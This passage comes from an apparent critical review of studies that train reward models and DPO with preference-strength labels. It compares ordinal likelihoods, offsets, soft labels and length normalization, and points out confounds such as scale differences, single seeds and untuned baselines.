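| Ordinal likelihood, asymmetric thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 of 12 |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 of 12 |

The symmetric ordinal likelihood has the best average on both benchmarks. Over the 12 cases, it leads the weight by an average of 1.8 points, the offset by 2.0 and the soft label by 4.3. In five of the 12, though, at least one of those three simpler losses did better, once by 3.9 points. The 12 cases are also not independent, because each trained model counts twice, once per benchmark.

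The ranking of the simpler losses depends on the benchmark. Weights beat offsets in five of six cases on RewardBench, consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, but in only two of six on RM-Bench. None of the losses reliably prevented models from favoring style over correctness. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, only two of the 36 models chose the correct answer more than half the time.

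These tables don't include results for the plain loss, so they can show which way of using preference strength worked best, but not whether using it was better than ignoring it.

The comparison may also favor the ordinal likelihood. The researchers tuned the threshold penalty and let it vary by model and dataset, but they report no similar search over the offsets, weights or soft-label targets. The ordinal likelihood can also learn from ties. In HelpSteer2, 1,911 of the 8,677 training pairs have an average score that rounds to 0. If the other losses ignored those pairs, part of the difference comes from additional data.

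Every model used the same random seed, so the tables do not show how much scores vary from run to run. The study's experiments with corrupted labels suggest that this variation may be large. A symmetric model scored 80.8% on RewardBench when the researchers moved 75% of the labels by one level, and 84.6% when they moved all of them. Its reasoning score rose from 72.6% to 88.1%. The overall gain of 3.8 points is larger than most of the differences between losses, and much of it is probably chance, because more corruption should not improve a model.

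### The size of errors

Afsharrad and colleagues do include the plain loss in a separate analysis. Llama trained on HelpSteer2 misranked 433 RewardBench pairs with the plain loss and 282 with the symmetric ordinal likelihood. This substantial difference, about 5% of the benchmark, is their most direct evidence that strength labels improve ranking, but it comes from one base model, one dataset and one seed.

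The researchers put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the plain model preferred the wrong response, it scored that response an average of 3.83 reward units higher than the right one, and at most about 20 higher. For the ordinal model, the average was 0.50 and the maximum about 2.5. The researchers describe the drop in the average as an 87% reduction in error severity.

Most of that reduction could come from a difference in reward scale. The threshold penalty keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while the plain model has no comparable limit. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would also bring its average error to 0.50, without changing any ranking. A fairer measure would divide each model's error by its typical reward gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

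The scale still matters if someone reads the gaps as probabilities. An erroneous gap of 20 means the plain model assigns a probability of almost 1 to a wrong answer. But a developer could correct general overconfidence by rescaling the rewards on held-out pairs, which requires no strength labels.

### Predicting the strength of new preferences

A reward model trained on strength labels should be able to predict them. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. The ordinal model used the thresholds it had learned in training. For the other losses, the researchers froze the trained reward model and fitted thresholds to its reward gaps on the training pairs.

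The first row of the table is a baseline, not in their paper, that calls every pair a tie. Its exact score follows from Wang and colleagues' count of 352 pairs without a tie in a validation set of the same size. The other figure uses the distribution of labels in the whole dataset.

| Method | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict a tie | 21.4% | About 55% |
| Weight, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
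| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Offset, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Symmetric ordinal likelihood | 29.7% | 72.5% |

The ordinal model learned something about strength. The other three do worse than the constant guess, which suggests that fitting the thresholds after training failed. One likely reason is that training had inflated the gaps on the training pairs, so thresholds fitted to them did not suit new pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test. The researchers conclude that thresholds must be learned jointly with the rewards, but this experiment does not rule out a better method of calibration.

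The paper's text gives higher figures for the ordinal model, about 55% exactly right and 85% within one level. These figures come from validation data for HelpSteer3, which has more than four times as many training pairs as HelpSteer2. On the HelpSteer2 pairs it was trained on, the ordinal model was exactly right 60.2% of the time, twice its rate on new pairs.

### What happens when strength labels are wrong

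The same study trained symmetric ordinal models on HelpSteer2 labels corrupted in two ways. The first moved a label up or down one level with equal probability, and the second replaced it with a random label.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, random label | RM-Bench, moved one level | RM-Bench, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
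| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

The first kind of corruption moves labels up and down equally often, so it creates no consistent bias for the learned thresholds to correct. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a model of annotators who use the scale too strictly or too leniently, and say the thresholds correct for that bias.

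Moving a label by one level changes the strength of a preference but never reverses it, since "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. If scores barely change when every strength is off by one level, benchmark accuracy must depend mainly on direction, which weakens the case for strength labels. Random labels, which often reverse the direction, lower scores far more.

This does not prove that strength is useless, because after the moves a "better" pair still has a higher label than a "slightly better" pair three times out of four, and the average of many moved labels stays close to the original. Shuffling the strengths among pairs while keeping the direction of each preference would remove that remaining information.

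### DPO with and without strength labels

Khorasani and colleagues compared objectives for training the language model itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 for 150 updates of 128 pairs, or just over half the dataset. They then used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score each model's answers to 800 new prompts against those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. A second test used length-corrected AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

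| Objective | Uses strength labels | Win rate against DPO (95% interval) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | | 16.4% |
| DPO with offsets of 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | 54.75% (51.38–58.19) | 15.7% |
| DPO with offsets of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | Yes | 52.81% (49.38–56.19) | 17.3% |
| Soft labels | Yes | 45.75% (42.44–49.19) | 13.7% |
| SimPO | No | 58.94% (55.56–62.38) | 15.3% |
| Length-normalized, offsets, constant noise scale | Yes | 56.56% (53.13–60.00) | 17.8% |
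| Length-normalized, offsets, learned noise scale | Yes | 65.31% (62.00–68.56) | 21.6% |

The first two rows differ only in the offset, so they come closest to isolating the effect of preference strength. The offset wins 54.75% of comparisons with the 8B model, but only 50.62% (47.19–53.94) with a 1B model, and it scores slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval. Any benefit from the offset is small and depends on the model and the judge.

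Even this comparison does not show that the labels caused the gain. Any positive offset makes training push harder to separate the two responses in a pair, so using the same offset for every pair might have worked as well, but the study does not include that run.

The third row is the baseline that Khorasani and colleagues name after Amini and colleagues' method. Its offset is 0.75 times the strength label, without the logarithm that Amini and colleagues used in their main experiments. It is therefore the same loss as the second row with smaller offsets, and its result does not show how well the original method would perform.

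Their soft labels are also unusual. The targets are 0.90, 0.988 and 0.999, so the two stronger labels are almost the same as ordinary labels of 1. It is surprising that such a small change did worse than DPO by a statistically significant amount. The 0.90 target for slight preferences, which sets a finite reward margin, may have done harm, or the result may reflect variation between training runs. The intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, because each model in the table comes from a single run.

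The researchers repeated three earlier variants of their method with a second seed, using the 1B model. Each variant's win rate changed by less than a point. This suggests that variation between seeds is too small to explain the best result in the table, though it could matter for differences of two or three points.

### Length normalization and the noise scale

SimPO does not use preference strength, yet it beats both versions of DPO with offsets under the Skywork judge. Its lead could come from its length normalization (an average over tokens), its constant required gap or the absence of a reference model. Under GPT-4.1, it scores below ordinary DPO, so its ranking also depends on the judge.

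Khorasani and colleagues recommend modifying DPO with offsets from strength labels, length normalization and a learned noise scale for each prompt. Without the noise scale, their method has a 56.56% win rate against DPO, close to the 54.75% for offsets alone and a little below SimPO. The study does not include a version that keeps the length normalization and the reference model but ignores strength, so its results don't show how much the strength labels add once length normalization is in place.

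Adding the learned noise scale produces the largest gain in the table. Compared directly, the version with the scale beat the one without it in 57.69% of comparisons (54.31–61.00). Two other ways of fitting the scale, each with a newly trained final model, gave win rates against DPO of 65.38% and 64.63%, so the result does not depend on one particular way of fitting it.

Without length normalization, however, the learned scale raised the win rate only from 54.75% to 55.81%. In that run, the scale came from the 1B model, which may have made it less suitable. The gain with length normalization also required much more training, since the five auxiliary 8B models that supply the data for the scale took 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model.

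Strength labels help fit the scale through the offsets. But the scale is the same for all of a prompt's pairs, so it works like a separate β for each prompt. Some of the gain might remain if the scale were fitted without strength labels. Shuffling the fitted scales among prompts would test whether the gain comes from matching each scale to its prompt.

### How much tuning can change

Khorasani and colleagues also trained their method without length normalization on HelpSteer2, using six combinations of learning rate and training length. With the same loss and strength labels, the win rate against DPO ranged from 50.0% to 60.3% on 224 prompts. The small number of prompts explains some of this range, since each win rate's interval extends about 6 points either side. Still, the range is wider than the difference between DPO and most of the alternatives in the 8B comparison.

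The researchers tuned the baselines only lightly, choosing settings from small grids with the 1B model and reusing them for the 8B model. Settings chosen this way can work badly, as they did for β-DPO, which won 57.59% of comparisons with DPO on HelpSteer2 but only 8.69% with the 8B model on HelpSteer3, where its answers were more than twice as long. That result reflects a failed training run more than the merits of changing β. The recommended method had an advantage because the researchers selected it from several variants on a separate set of 400 prompts. Its win rate was 68.00% on those prompts and 65.31% on the 800 new ones, which is the fairer figure.

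### Controls that ignore strength

A comparison in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows why a gain over the plain loss is not enough. The paper trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 31,000 role-play examples in which each response was graded good, normal or bad, and tested it on 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The scores average four measures, including how often the model ranked a pair correctly and how often the response it scored highest was a good one.

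| Reward model | Uses grades | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | No | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Offset loss | Yes | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Rating distribution | No | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Rating distribution | Yes | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Adding an offset improves on the plain loss, but a model that predicts a distribution of ratings and ignores the grades improves on it by as much. Comparing the last two rows is a better test of the grades because both models have the same form. In that comparison, using the grades adds 1.1 and 2.1 points. Three of the four measures also use these grades to decide whether the model was right, which favors a model trained on them.

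The comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues has the strongest design of those using human strength labels, because it included a random-order control and many runs. Even so, it could not establish the 0.6-point gain from annotators' own labels.

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, a study needs seven or eight runs per objective to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two objectives, and more than 60 runs per objective to detect a difference of 1 point.
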